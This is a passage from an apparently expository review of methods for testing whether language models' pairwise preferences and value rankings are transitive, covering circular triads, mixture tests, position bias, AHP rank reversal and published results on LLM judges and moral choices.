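|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.6 | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Wasson and colleagues use the first two rows to show that a respondent can pass either the weak test or the mixture test and fail the other. The first row passes the weak test because no majority choice contradicts the order honesty, care, privacy. It fails the mixture test because a respondent who always puts honesty above care and care above privacy can only be using rankings that put honesty above privacy, yet privacy beats honesty half the time. The second row fails the weak test because privacy beats honesty 60 percent of the time, which makes the majority choices form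 a loop. It passes the mixture test because a respondent could produce these numbers by using the order honesty, care, privacy for 40 percent of questions and each of three other orders for 20 percent: care, privacy, honesty; privacy, honesty, care; and privacy, care, honesty. The third row shows that a respondent can pass even the strict test and fail the mixture test.

Some papers use a stricter standard, strong stochastic transitivity, which makes their results sound more dramatic. It requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. All four rows fail it, including the last, which fits a ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests seven open-weight models and finds that they fail this standard in nearly all cases. It concludes that no single ordering with random noise can explain the choices. That is correct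 if the noise affects every item equally, which is what the paper means by "random utility". But a single ranking can also fail the test if some items are noisier than others, as the Thurstone model of Mazeika and colleagues allows. The failures are therefore evidence against Bradley-Terry, but not necessarily evidence of cycles.

Researchers who count answers instead of reading probabilities also have to allow for sampling error. Ten answers per pair are too few to distinguish the third row from a respondent who always follows one ranking. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) handles this with Bayes factors, which measure how much better or worse a transitive model accounts for the answers than an unrestricted model.

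### Telling a stable cycle from its imitations

Near-ties are the most common source of false cycles. Suppose a model has no preference among three values and answers each pair ten times. About 11 percent of the time, the results will show a cycle in which every winner gets at least six of the ten answers. Seven tied values form 35 triples, so nearly four such cycles would appear by chance on average. With 50 answers per pair, a given triple has only a 0.2 percent chance of showing a cycle in which every winner gets at least 60 percent. Collecting more answers therefore removes most false cycles, provided that the model's answers to the same pair can vary.

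If the loop remains, its strength narrows down the explanation. Under the limit for mixtures, a respondent who switches between rankings can't produce a loop whose three winning percentages average more than two-thirds. Switching could therefore explain a loop where each winning percentage is 60%, but not one where each is 80%.

Position bias can create a cycle or a consistent ranking, depending on how the researcher orders the options. If a model always picks the first option, its answers to "honesty or care", "care or privacy" and "privacy or honesty" form a loop. Changing the last question to "honesty or privacy" turns the loop into a ranking. Asking each question in both orders exposes the bias, because no value wins in both positions. Prompt wording needs a similar check. *Multiple latent orderings* repeated its test within a single wording and a single order, and the violations of the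 strong standard remained significant for every model and task.

It also helps to check which items appear in the most violations. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's judgments about Denver's population are unusually inconsistent, with 13.8 percent of triples that include the city violating the strong standard, compared with 5.7 percent of triples overall. A researcher who finds one value in most of the loops should first check how the questions describe that value.

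A change of context is harder to rule out. If one story sets honesty against care, a second sets care against privacy and a third sets privacy against honesty, a loop may only mean that the stakes differed. The father's three replies avoid this problem because the story and the replies stay the same in every pair. But the respondent may still apply different standards to different pairs. Comparing the full answer with the refusal draws attention to the daughter's confidence, while comparing the refusal with the lie draws attention to deception. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) describes a similar effect in search: models' judgments can be intransitive when documents are relevant to a query in several valid ways. Asking the same questions again won't remove a loop of this kind, because it is a real feature of the choices.

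Averaging across contexts can also create a loop. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one context and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but their averages, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, form a loop. With the mixture test, the average must pass if every context passes, but it can also pass when no single context does. Researchers should therefore test each context before pooling.

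Singh and Davidov test for cycles by splitting the average margins between items into a part that a single set of scores can explain and a cyclic remainder, then checking whether the remainder is larger than noise would produce. In their simulations, this detected inconsistencies much more often than Kendall and Babington Smith's test, which counts cyclic triads. They developed the method for numerical answers, though they also discuss either-or choices. Their definition of "cyclic" includes preferences that don't form a loop. For example, if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, a single set of scores implies that A beats C by 2, so a margin of 1 leaves a cyclic remainder. A significant result therefore needs a further check for whether any preferences form a loop.

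### Cycles in language model judges

Most evidence on cycles comes from models that judge the quality of texts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare chatbots' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval. This benchmark ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers them to a fixed opponent. The researchers ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4.0 percent of instructions when the three chatbots clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5 percent when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences violated it on 21 to 23 percent of instructions for every set of three chatbots.

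Few of these violations were loops. Xu and colleagues counted any average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and recorded a violation if A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. That pattern is reasonable when small differences add up. Without the tie band, the violation rates fell to between 0.2 and 2.9 percent for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.2 and 2.0 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. When the chatbots being compared were close, GPT-3.5-Turbo had fewer loops than GPT-4-Turbo (2.0 against 2.9 percent), even though it is the weaker judge. Xu and colleagues suggest that other biases kept its choices consistent. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a loop.

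Position effects accounted for nearly all the remaining violations. When GPT-4-Turbo compared three close chatbots using the standard prompt, it had 68 violations, ties included. Only one of these was among the 217 instructions on which all three preferences stayed the same when the order changed. Asking the judge to reason first raised the number of such instructions to 301, but violations without the tie band also rose, from 23 to 47. Reasoning can therefore make a model less sensitive to order without making its choices more transitive.

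The loops mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues added up the results for each chatbot. Among 20 chatbots, they found no loops when they compared each pair in both orders, and one when they kept a single answer in a random order. Smaller mismatches in the win rates still affected the rankings. When each of the 20 took a turn as the fixed opponent, only 20 percent of the chatbots kept the same rank. Comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley-Terry model slightly raised the ranking's correlation with human preferences, from 0.950 to 0.964.

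Studies with newer judges reach similar conclusions about loops. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. If a model's choice changed with the order of the two texts, they counted it as a tie. The rate of true loops was 0.0 percent for all six models on both sets of texts. Between 4 and 29 percent of triples were still non-transitive, nearly all because two close pairs tied and the third did not.

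Brocai and Becker also tested whether non-transitivity predicts bad rankings. Gemma-3-4B had by far the most violations on the readability texts (27 percent, compared with about 11 percent for GPT-5.4-nano), yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Giving the same answer in both orders for texts that humans rated far apart did predict accuracy. With only 12 combinations of model and texts, the study could have missed a moderate effect of non-transitivity. Its advice is still useful for values, where a reversal between two values that the model otherwise ranks far apart deserves more attention than several reversals between neighbours.

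*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that controlling for position can exclude most triples from a check for cycles. Four judges compared summaries of 200 news articles, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. When the judges had to choose, between 24 and 53 percent of their choices flipped with the order of the summaries. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles only in triples where all three winners stayed the same in both orders. In the worst cases, 117 to 161 of 800 triples qualified. At most 1.7 percent of the qualifying triples were cycles.

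A judge that flipped coins would also have about 100 qualifying triples out of 800, but a quarter of them would be loops. The judges' low loop rate therefore shows that their stable choices contain real information. But this rate applies only to the easier triples, because the filter removes close comparisons, which are the most likely to form loops. Even finding no loops in 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5 percent.

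Cycle rates are hard to compare because studies count cycles differently. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. It classes a triple as untestable if B has beaten both A and C, because the choice between A and C can't then complete a cycle. If the total excludes these triples, random choices would produce a violation rate of about 33 percent instead of 25. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its denominator, how it treats ties and how it controls for order.

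### Consistency within a run and agreement between runs

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel and colleagues used ζ where the ranking could decide who gets help. Three small open models made pairwise comparisons within each of four groups: 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had sought housing in St. Louis, and 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. The researchers asked about a random 40 percent of the pairs in each group, then repeated this with a new sample. They estimated ζ within each run and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

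| Model | Youth ζ | Youth τ | Families ζ | Families τ | Emergency ζ | Emergency τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.923 | 0.87 | 0.880 | 0.90 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 0.85 | 0.887 | 0.82 | 0.885 | 0.84 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.925 | 0.79 | 0.930 | 0.82 | 0.897 |

All of these values are far better than chance, which gives a ζ close to 0 for lists this long. Even the lowest, 0.79, means that only about one triple in twenty was circular. Llama had the highest ζ in all four groups and Qwen the highest τ, so Pokharel and colleagues conclude that neither measure can replace the other. The results for the families clearly support this. For the young people, however, Llama and Qwen differed in τ by only about 0.001, and for the emergency patients all three models scored nearly the same, so the order of the models there could easily be due to chance. The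 models tested, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, are also far weaker than the systems now in wide use.

Several features of the setup could have added loops. Each comparison was shown in only one order, chosen at random, so position bias would count as inconsistency. The prompts also allowed the answer "Tie", which the triad formula doesn't account for. Sometimes a model named one person and then argued for the other, and a second model had to decide which person the first had meant.

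Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triples stayed about the same whether they analysed a tenth of the people or all of them. This would happen on average for any pattern of errors, because they drew the smaller groups at random from the same comparisons, and a random triple from a random subgroup is a random triple from the whole. The result therefore doesn't support their inference that, contrary to the Bradley-Terry model, the language models' errors don't become rarer as the gap between two people grows. It does support their practical advice to estimate ζ on a small sample before running the full set of comparisons.

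Agreement between runs depends heavily on how many comparisons each item gets. In simulations with ζ fixed at 0.5, τ between runs was about 0.55 for 20 items and 0.79 for 100, because each item in the longer list was compared more often. With 30 items and a ζ of about 0.86, two runs that each used a fifth of the pairs also had a τ of about 0.55, and τ rose as the runs used more pairs.

If ζ is high but the runs disagree, Pokharel and colleagues recommend comparing more pairs. If ζ is low, they say no amount of extra data will help. That is true of new pairs, but asking the same pairs again can help a lot. Suppose a model has a real ranking of seven values and follows it 70 percent of the time in every pair. With one answer per pair, ζ averages about 0.48. Taking the majority of 15 independent answers per pair raises the average to about 0.88, but would not remove a stable cycle.

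## Testing for rank reversal

Rank reversal is a change in the order of two items caused by adding or removing a third. It can happen even when the answers contain no loop. For example, a researcher might find that care ranks above honesty in a list of care, honesty and privacy, then remove privacy and find that honesty ranks above care, without asking any new questions.

Critics say that rank reversal breaks the principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that whether A ranks above B should depend only on how A compares with B, whatever other items are present. The economist Kenneth Arrow used this principle in a 1950 theorem about voting, which *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) restates. With three or more candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings can satisfy independence, respect every unanimous preference and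 avoid making one voter a dictator. The same limit applies when a researcher treats each scenario as a voter and combines the scenarios into one ranking. Measuring how much a particular ranking changes therefore makes more sense than looking for a method that never produces reversals.

### How a copy changes the winner

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) usually has two layers, criteria and options. In the father's case, the criteria could be honesty, care and privacy, and the options could be the three replies. To get an option's overall score, the researcher multiplies its score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds up the results. Belton and Gear showed in 1983 that adding a copy of one option can reverse the order of the original options. *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) works through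 a version of Belton and Gear's example with three equally weighted criteria.

| Option | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard procedure, called the distributive mode, divides each score by its column total, so that the scores on each criterion sum to 1. The totals here are 11, 11 and 18. The overall scores are

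A = (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18) / 3 = 0.45

B = (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18) / 3 = 0.47

and C gets 0.08, so B wins. Now add option D, an exact copy of B. The column totals become 20, 12 and 27, and the scores are

A = (1/20 + 9/12 + 8/27) / 3 = 0.37

B = D = (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27) / 3 = 0.29

A now leads, although no score or weight has changed. The copy added 9 points to the first column but only 1 to the second, so B's advantage over A on the first criterion shrank from 8/11 to 8/20 (0.73 to 0.40), while A's advantage on the second shrank only from 8/11 to 8/12 (0.73 to 0.67). Scaling each column to sum to 1 had the same effect as giving the first criterion less weight.

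Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, describe rank reversal as an unnoticed change in the unit of measurement, and show that it can happen without adding a copy of an existing option. In their example, one option leads another by 0.523 to 0.477. Adding a third option that is the best on two of the five lowest-level criteria puts the trailing option ahead, by 0.346 to 0.321.

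Removing a criterion can also reverse a ranking if the criteria are in groups. Wedley and Wijnmalen take an example from Finan and Hurley in which two options tie on one criterion. Removing that criterion should not affect the ranking, but its weight of 0.33 passes to the other two criteria in its group, which raises each of them from 0.11 to 0.275 and reverses the ranking. A researcher who groups values into families and later drops a value should therefore share its weight among all the remaining values in proportion to their weights. Wedley and Wijnmalen prove that this cannot reverse the ranking when the options tie on the dropped criterion.

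### Should a copy matter?

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argued that reversals like these make AHP rankings arbitrary. He traced the problem to the assumption that criteria weights can be set without regard to the options being compared. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, recount that Harker and Vargas objected to using an exact copy and Dyer answered with a near copy. If D is a near copy of B that scores 8, 1 and 8, it is no better than B on any criterion, but adding it still puts A ahead of B by 0.37 to 0.30.

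Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that copies can legitimately change what an option is worth. They borrow an example from Corbin and Marley, in which a woman choosing between two hats slightly prefers one. When the shop assistant finds another hat identical to that one, the woman buys the other design, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty and his co-authors also reject treating rarity as another criterion, because each option's score would then depend on how many others there were, which contradicts the assumption of independence.

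The hat example shows that rationality doesn't always require independence. But it doesn't justify dividing by column totals, because this penalises a copied option whether or not the respondent cares about rarity. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversal doesn't invalidate the method, but that users have to identify the situations that suit it. Copies should rarely count when ranking values. Honesty doesn't become less important when someone adds "truthfulness" to the list, and a reply doesn't serve the father any less well because the assistant could have phrased it differently.

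The wider dispute remains open. Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, reviewed 130 articles on the subject, 99 of them about AHP. They also found reversals in several competing methods, so switching methods does not by itself solve the problem.

### Remedies and their costs

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. This is now called the ideal mode. In the example, A scores (1/9 + 1 + 8/9) / 3 = 0.67 and B scores (1 + 1/9 + 1) / 3 = 0.70. Adding a copy of B doesn't change these scores, because the best score on each criterion stays the same.

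A new option can still cause a reversal if it scores higher than every existing option on a criterion. For example, if it scores 18 on the first criterion and 1 on the others, B's score on the first criterion falls from 1 to 0.5, and A overtakes B by 0.65 to 0.54. Saaty and colleagues avoid this by continuing to measure scores against the original best option and letting new options score above 1. But Ishizaka and Siraj point out that removing that original option can still cause a reversal.

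The ranking also depends on which option's scores serve as the unit. With the weights still equal, B beats A by 10.2 to 3 when every score is expressed as a multiple of A's, but A beats B by 10 to 3 when scores are multiples of B's. "Equally important" is therefore ambiguous until the respondent knows which amounts of each criterion to compare. Salo and Hämäläinen raised the same objection to the usual AHP questions.

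Wedley and Wijnmalen instead keep dividing by the totals but adjust the criterion weights whenever the options change. The researcher increases each weight in proportion to its column total, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. After the copy of B joins the example, the weights become 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34, and B leads A by 0.32 to 0.31, the same ratio as before. The drawback is that the weights no longer describe how important the criteria are in general, only how important they are for one set of options.

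Multiplicative aggregation avoids the problem by multiplying scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, A gets 1 × 9 × 8 = 72 and B gets 9 × 1 × 9 = 81. Dividing a column by any number changes every product by the same factor, so adding a copy cannot affect the order. However, multiplication favours compromises. Ishizaka and Siraj give the example of someone who likes apples and pears equally. Multiplying ranks a bag of five apples and four pears (20) above a bag of 15 apples and one pear (15), even though the first bag holds nine pieces of fruit and the second holds 16. Similarly, a reply that scored very badly on one value could hardly make up for it on the others.

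Saaty and colleagues also object that a score below 1 can count for more under a less important criterion. For example, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.81 when raised to a criterion weight of 0.3, but 0.62 when raised to a weight of 0.7. This objection is weaker, because only the ratios between options affect a multiplicative ranking. Multiplying a whole column of scores by 10 would remove the apparent paradox and leave the order unchanged.

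Ishizaka and Siraj summarise published advice on choosing between the two additive modes. The distributive mode suits a set of options that is fixed, or one in which the options may properly affect each other. The ideal mode suits a set that may change and in which the other options should not affect the result. Replies to a moral dilemma usually form a set of this second kind, so the ideal mode is the better default for them.

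### Reversals in a single list of values

A researcher who compares values only with each other has one comparison matrix and no separate criteria. Making the weights sum to 1 then divides them all by the same number, so their order stays the same. If the judgments are perfectly consistent, dropping a value does not change the ratios among the remaining values' weights.

Inconsistent judgments can still cause a reversal. In a five-item example from Ishizaka and Siraj, the respondent calls *b* twice as important as *a*, *b* equal to *e*, and *a* four times as important as *e*. The last two judgments imply that *a* is four times as important as *b*, which contradicts the direct answer by a factor of eight. With all five items, *a* leads *b* by 0.341 to 0.313. Without *e*, *b* leads by 0.421 to 0.344. The full matrix passes Saaty's test, with a consistency ratio (CR) of 0.07. Calculating the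 weights with the geometric mean doesn't remove the reversal. A researcher should ask again for the three conflicting judgments.

Plain choices can produce a reversal with no contradiction at all. Suppose a model makes the following choices, with the same number of answers for each pair:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Honesty against care | Honesty wins 55% |
| Honesty against privacy | Honesty wins 60% |
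| Care against privacy | Care wins 90% |

With 100 answers per pair, care has 45 + 90 = 135 wins, honesty has 55 + 60 = 115 and privacy has 50. Care leads because it beat privacy 90 to 10. The Bradley-Terry model also ranks care first, since its ranking follows the win totals when every pair has the same number of answers. It predicts that care will beat honesty about 57 percent of the time, although care won only 45 percent of those comparisons. If the researcher drops privacy, only the direct comparison remains, and honesty leads 55 to 45.

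A check for circular triads would find none in these choices, because honesty beats both other values and care beats privacy. The choices also pass the test for a mixture of rankings. The reversal comes entirely from using each value's results against privacy to rank honesty and care.

Ranking the values by their majority choices would give honesty, care, privacy. When there are no loops or ties, dropping a value can't change the order of the rest. When there are loops, Sana and colleagues delete the comparisons with the smallest margins until a ranking fits. The drawback is that, without a loop, a 55 percent win counts as much as a 90 percent win. To choose between the majority order and the order by win totals, the researcher has to decide what "higher priority" means. If it means usually prevailing in a direct conflict, the majority order is the right one. If it means prevailing most often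 across the whole list, win totals are appropriate, but the claim is then specific to that list.

### Telling the sources apart

In the 55-60-90 example, the aggregation method causes the reversal, and the researcher can address it by choosing a method that matches the question or by reporting both orders. Collecting more answers on some pairs than others can also change the ranking, even when the win rates and the list of values stay the same. Suppose the researcher collects 1,000 answers on honesty against care and 100 on each other pair. Honesty then has 610 wins to care's 540, and a Bradley-Terry fit also puts honesty first, because most of the data come from the honesty-care pair. The researcher can fix this by collecting equal numbers of answers on each pair or by weighting the pairs equally in the calculation.

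A reversal can also come from the respondent. A model might prefer the refusal to the full answer when it sees only those two replies, but prefer the full answer when it also sees the white lie. No formula can correct this change in preference, so the researcher should report the preference separately for each set of options. The change may even be reasonable, because the white lie might draw the model's attention to honesty and make it look more critically at a reply that withholds the truth.

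### Four tests

**Drop each value in turn.** This test needs no new answers. The researcher removes one value, recalculates the ranking from the remaining pairs, and counts how many pairs of values have swapped places. Sana and colleagues turn the result into a score between 0 and 1:

σ = 1 − (total number of swaps) / (*m* × (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2)

where *m* is the number of items. A score of 1 means that no removal changes the order, and 0 means that every removal reverses it completely. In the 55-60-90 example, one of the three removals causes a swap, so σ is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Seven values allow up to 105 swaps.

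The answers are the same throughout, so a change in the respondent's choices can't have caused a swap. If the swap disappears when every pair has equal weight, the cause was an unbalanced set of pairs. If it remains, the researcher should look at the direct comparison between the two values that swapped. A 55 percent win rate from 100 independent answers has a standard error of about 5 points, so it's compatible with a tie, and the two values should share a rank. If the direct result is clear, the aggregation method is obscuring it.

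Sana and colleagues calculated σ for five voting rules on 1,070 Scottish local elections. The Borda rule, which with complete ballots gives the same order as counting pairwise wins, most often had the highest σ. In one ward it scored 0.93, compared with 0.80 for counting only first choices. Win totals are therefore fairly stable compared with other voting rules. However, each Scottish voter supplied a ranking, so no ballot could contain a loop, whereas a language model's separate answers may contain loops.

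One test for rank reversal is to add a near-duplicate of an existing value, such as "truthfulness" alongside honesty. The researcher can first simulate an exact copy by duplicating honesty's results and entering 50 percent for honesty against its copy. If other values swap places in the ranking, the calculation is sensitive to duplicates, as in the earlier example where adding "truthfulness" moved care ahead of privacy. The researcher then asks the model to compare "truthfulness" with each of the seven original values, which takes 84 new questions with six scenarios and both option orders.

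If the model treats the words as synonyms, honesty and truthfulness should each win about half of their comparisons with each other and have similar win rates against the other values. If they do, but the order of the other values changes, the researcher should merge the two. If their win rates differ clearly, the model is responding either to the wording or to a real difference in meaning. Merging them would then hide that difference, so the researcher should check the definitions and try another synonym.

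**Splitting one value in two**, such as replacing care with physical care and emotional care, tests whether the level of detail affects the weights. Suppose honesty, care and privacy have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the respondent rates each kind of care as half as important as care as a whole, each gets 0.15 and the total stays at 0.3. If the respondent rates each kind as equal in importance to the whole, rescaling gives honesty 0.38, each kind of care 0.23 and privacy 0.15, so care overtakes honesty with a total of 0.46.

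If the combined weight of the two kinds of care stays the same as the weight of care before the split, this suggests that the respondent takes the breadth of each value into account. If the total rises, claims such as "care outweighs honesty" depend on how finely the researcher divided the list. People's weights show a similar splitting bias. To keep the total fixed, the researcher can ask about care as a whole first, then divide its weight between the two kinds. Plain choices give no total to compare, and the two kinds of care may well have different ranks, so the researcher checks whether the values that weren't split keep their order.

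To test whether a third option changes the model's preference, the researcher asks it to choose between the refusal and the full answer, then asks again with the white lie visible. The simplest design tells the model to choose only between the first two replies and presents the third as another assistant's suggestion. If the preference changes more than it does when the researcher repeats the original question, the third option has influenced the choice. The extra text alone could cause this, so a control version should include an unrelated reply of similar length instead.

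The results are harder to interpret if the model may choose any of the three options. Suppose it picks the refusal and the full answer equally often, and the researcher adds a reworded refusal. The two refusals might then get 25 percent each and the full answer 50 percent. The original refusal trails the full answer by two to one, although the model still chooses to refuse half the time. A clearer sign of rank reversal is an option whose share rises when another is added. No fixed mixture of rankings can produce this, because a new option can only take first place away from the old ones. The researcher should show the three options in all six orders, since adding a third option also changes the positions of the others.

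### When stronger preferences change the order

A ranking can also reverse while the list stays the same, as in Bozóki and Csató's chess example, where the eigenvector ranking depended on the number entered for a win. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, from December 2025, examines what happens when every preference becomes stronger by the same rule. Its example comes from a NASA manual in which astronauts compared 20 capabilities for a planned space station orbiting the Moon. The manual's matrix has a 2 when one capability is more important than another and a 1 for a tie. For the first six capabilities, Saaty's eigenvector method ranks trash removal just above a table (0.163 against 0.162). When 6 replaces 2, the table ranks above trash removal (0.147 against 0.137). The original matrix has a CR of 0.08, which passes Saaty's test.

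The geometric mean gives these two capabilities equal weights whichever number is used. The paper proves that the method is always immune to this reversal, because raising every judgment to the same power raises every unscaled weight to that power too, which preserves their order. The eigenvector method's reversal doesn't violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, since the set of options stays the same.

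A later article by the same researchers corrects the paper's claim that this type of reversal is new. *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices* (Calvo and Mazurek, 2026) credits Genest and colleagues with showing the effect in 1993, and Petróczy and Csató with formalising the requirement in 2021. It adds an estimate of how often the effect happens. Calvo and Mazurek generated 5,000 random patterns of wins, losses and ties for each list length, then compared the eigenvector rankings when a win counted as 2 with the rankings when it counted as 3 to 9. No ranking of three items changed, but 36.3 percent changed for five items and 79.6 percent for seven. Among seven-item matrices with a CR below 0.1, 77.6 percent still changed. The top item changed in 12.1 percent of all seven-item matrices.

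These rates are much higher than a researcher should expect from a respondent with settled priorities, because the simulated choices were random and the count includes cases in which two tied items separated. If a respondent's choices fit a strict ranking, the eigenvector method returns that ranking whatever number represents a win. The results do show that a low CR offers little protection against rank reversal when the choices have no clear order.

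### Direct tests on language models

Sana and colleagues describe one direct test on language models, from *Measuring the inconsistency of large language models in preferential ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024). The test measures how a ranking of answers changes when the researchers remove the correct answer. Sana and colleagues criticise its use of edit distance, which doesn't distinguish between swapping the third and fourth choices and swapping the first and tenth. σ counts swaps between neighbours, so the second change is much larger by that measure.

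Removing a correct answer also differs from removing a value, because it takes away the option that a capable model should rank first. The remaining answers may all be wrong, so the model may have little reason to prefer any of them. The test therefore gives no estimate of how often rankings of honesty, care and privacy would reverse. To test values, a researcher can start by dropping each one in turn from the saved pairwise answers, but only new questions with a third option can show whether the model's own choices change.

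## What these tests have found in language models' moral choices

Researchers disagree about whether language models have coherent priorities. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that models' choices fit a single scale of preferences, and that the fit improves as models grow. In 2026, two teams using other tests concluded that models are much less coherent. The results differ less than the conclusions suggest, because a model's choices can contain very few loops (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) and still fail a strict test.

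### The evidence for coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They asked 23 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, which of two events they would prefer. They then used the answers to give each event a score, which they call its utility.

Larger models did better on each measure of coherence. They chose the same event more consistently when the researchers repeated or reordered a question. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a loop, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin flips. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

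*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted the winner in 94.4 percent of held-out pairs on average. The lowest figure among the 28 combinations of model and topic was 88.9 percent.

These choices are far from random, but 500 varied events make a fairly easy test. Almost any respondent will prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, so few random triples consist of three close calls. A ranking can also predict most choices even when some of them contradict each other. At 94.4 percent accuracy, about one choice in 21 would go against the ranking, and one is enough to create a loop.

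### How much depends on the wording

The most disputed claim in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, an exchange rate the researchers calculated from the model's choices about saving people with terminal illnesses. They asked the model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. Critics object that this can sound like asking which of two pieces of news is more welcome. A respondent could welcome one piece of news more without being willing to let anyone die for it.

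One critic reran part of the experiment with a prompt that stated who would die under each option. With this prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nations and between religions. The original team replied that they had meant each option to be read as news and judged against a baseline, and that the terminal-illness questions already made clear the need to choose between the two groups. They also said that letting models reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

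Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software-engineering logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the model's utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

Exchange rates can change a lot under a new wording even when the utilities remain strongly correlated. Suppose the new wording halves the gap between a model's utilities for saving the same number of people in two countries. Under the logarithmic curve that the researchers use, an exchange rate of 10 to 1 would fall to about 3 to 1. The correlation across the whole list could stay close to 1, because the other utilities need not change. The evidence therefore supports the order of the outcomes better than the exchange rates between them.

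### Seven moral principles, 60 sets of choices

A coherent ranking of events doesn't guarantee a coherent ranking of values, since each event involves many values at once. Wasson and colleagues, most of them at the University of Missouri, tested values more directly in a study published in November 2026. They asked models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated a different one of seven principles. Each model saw all 21 pairs of principles in six blocks of decreasing severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model.

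The study tested five models between January and April 2026, all with reasoning turned off. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed three tests: whether the more probable choices fit one ranking, whether the model followed that ranking at least 90 percent of the time in every pair, and whether some mixture of rankings could produce the exact probabilities. The last column counts the loops in the study's published results, out of 420 triples per model.

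| Model | One ranking | One ranking, decisively | Mixture of rankings | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' choices have only "partial and unstable" transitive structure. The 60 percent pass rate is far above chance, though it looks poor for a requirement as basic as having a ranking. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choices fit a ranking, so coin flips would pass just 0.24 percent of the time. If all 60 sets had come from coin flips, there would be only a 13 percent chance that at least one would pass.

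Of the 24 sets that fit no ranking, 15 had only one loop among their 35 triples. A respondent can have at most three loops on seven values and still do clearly better than chance, and only two sets had more than that. Overall, 1.9 percent of triples formed loops, compared with 0.5 percent for GPT-5.2.

These rates are similar to the rate of under 1 percent that Mazeika and colleagues reported for their largest models. The two studies appear to disagree mainly because one reports the share of triples that form loops and the other reports the share of sets with no loops. If each triple had an independent 1 percent chance of being a loop, a set of 35 triples would still contain at least one loop about 30 percent of the time.

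The other two tests are harder to pass. A respondent with firm principles could fail the decisive test because they found two of the acts about equally bad. DeepSeek's result is still informative, since the model had a ranking in nine sets and followed none of those rankings decisively. A user who asks DeepSeek such a question once may well get an answer that contradicts the model's own ranking.

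The mixture test compares exact probabilities, so a very small mismatch counts as a failure, even when the model's ranking is obvious. Wasson and colleagues report only whether each set passed, not how far off the failures were, so some of the 47 failures may be trivial.
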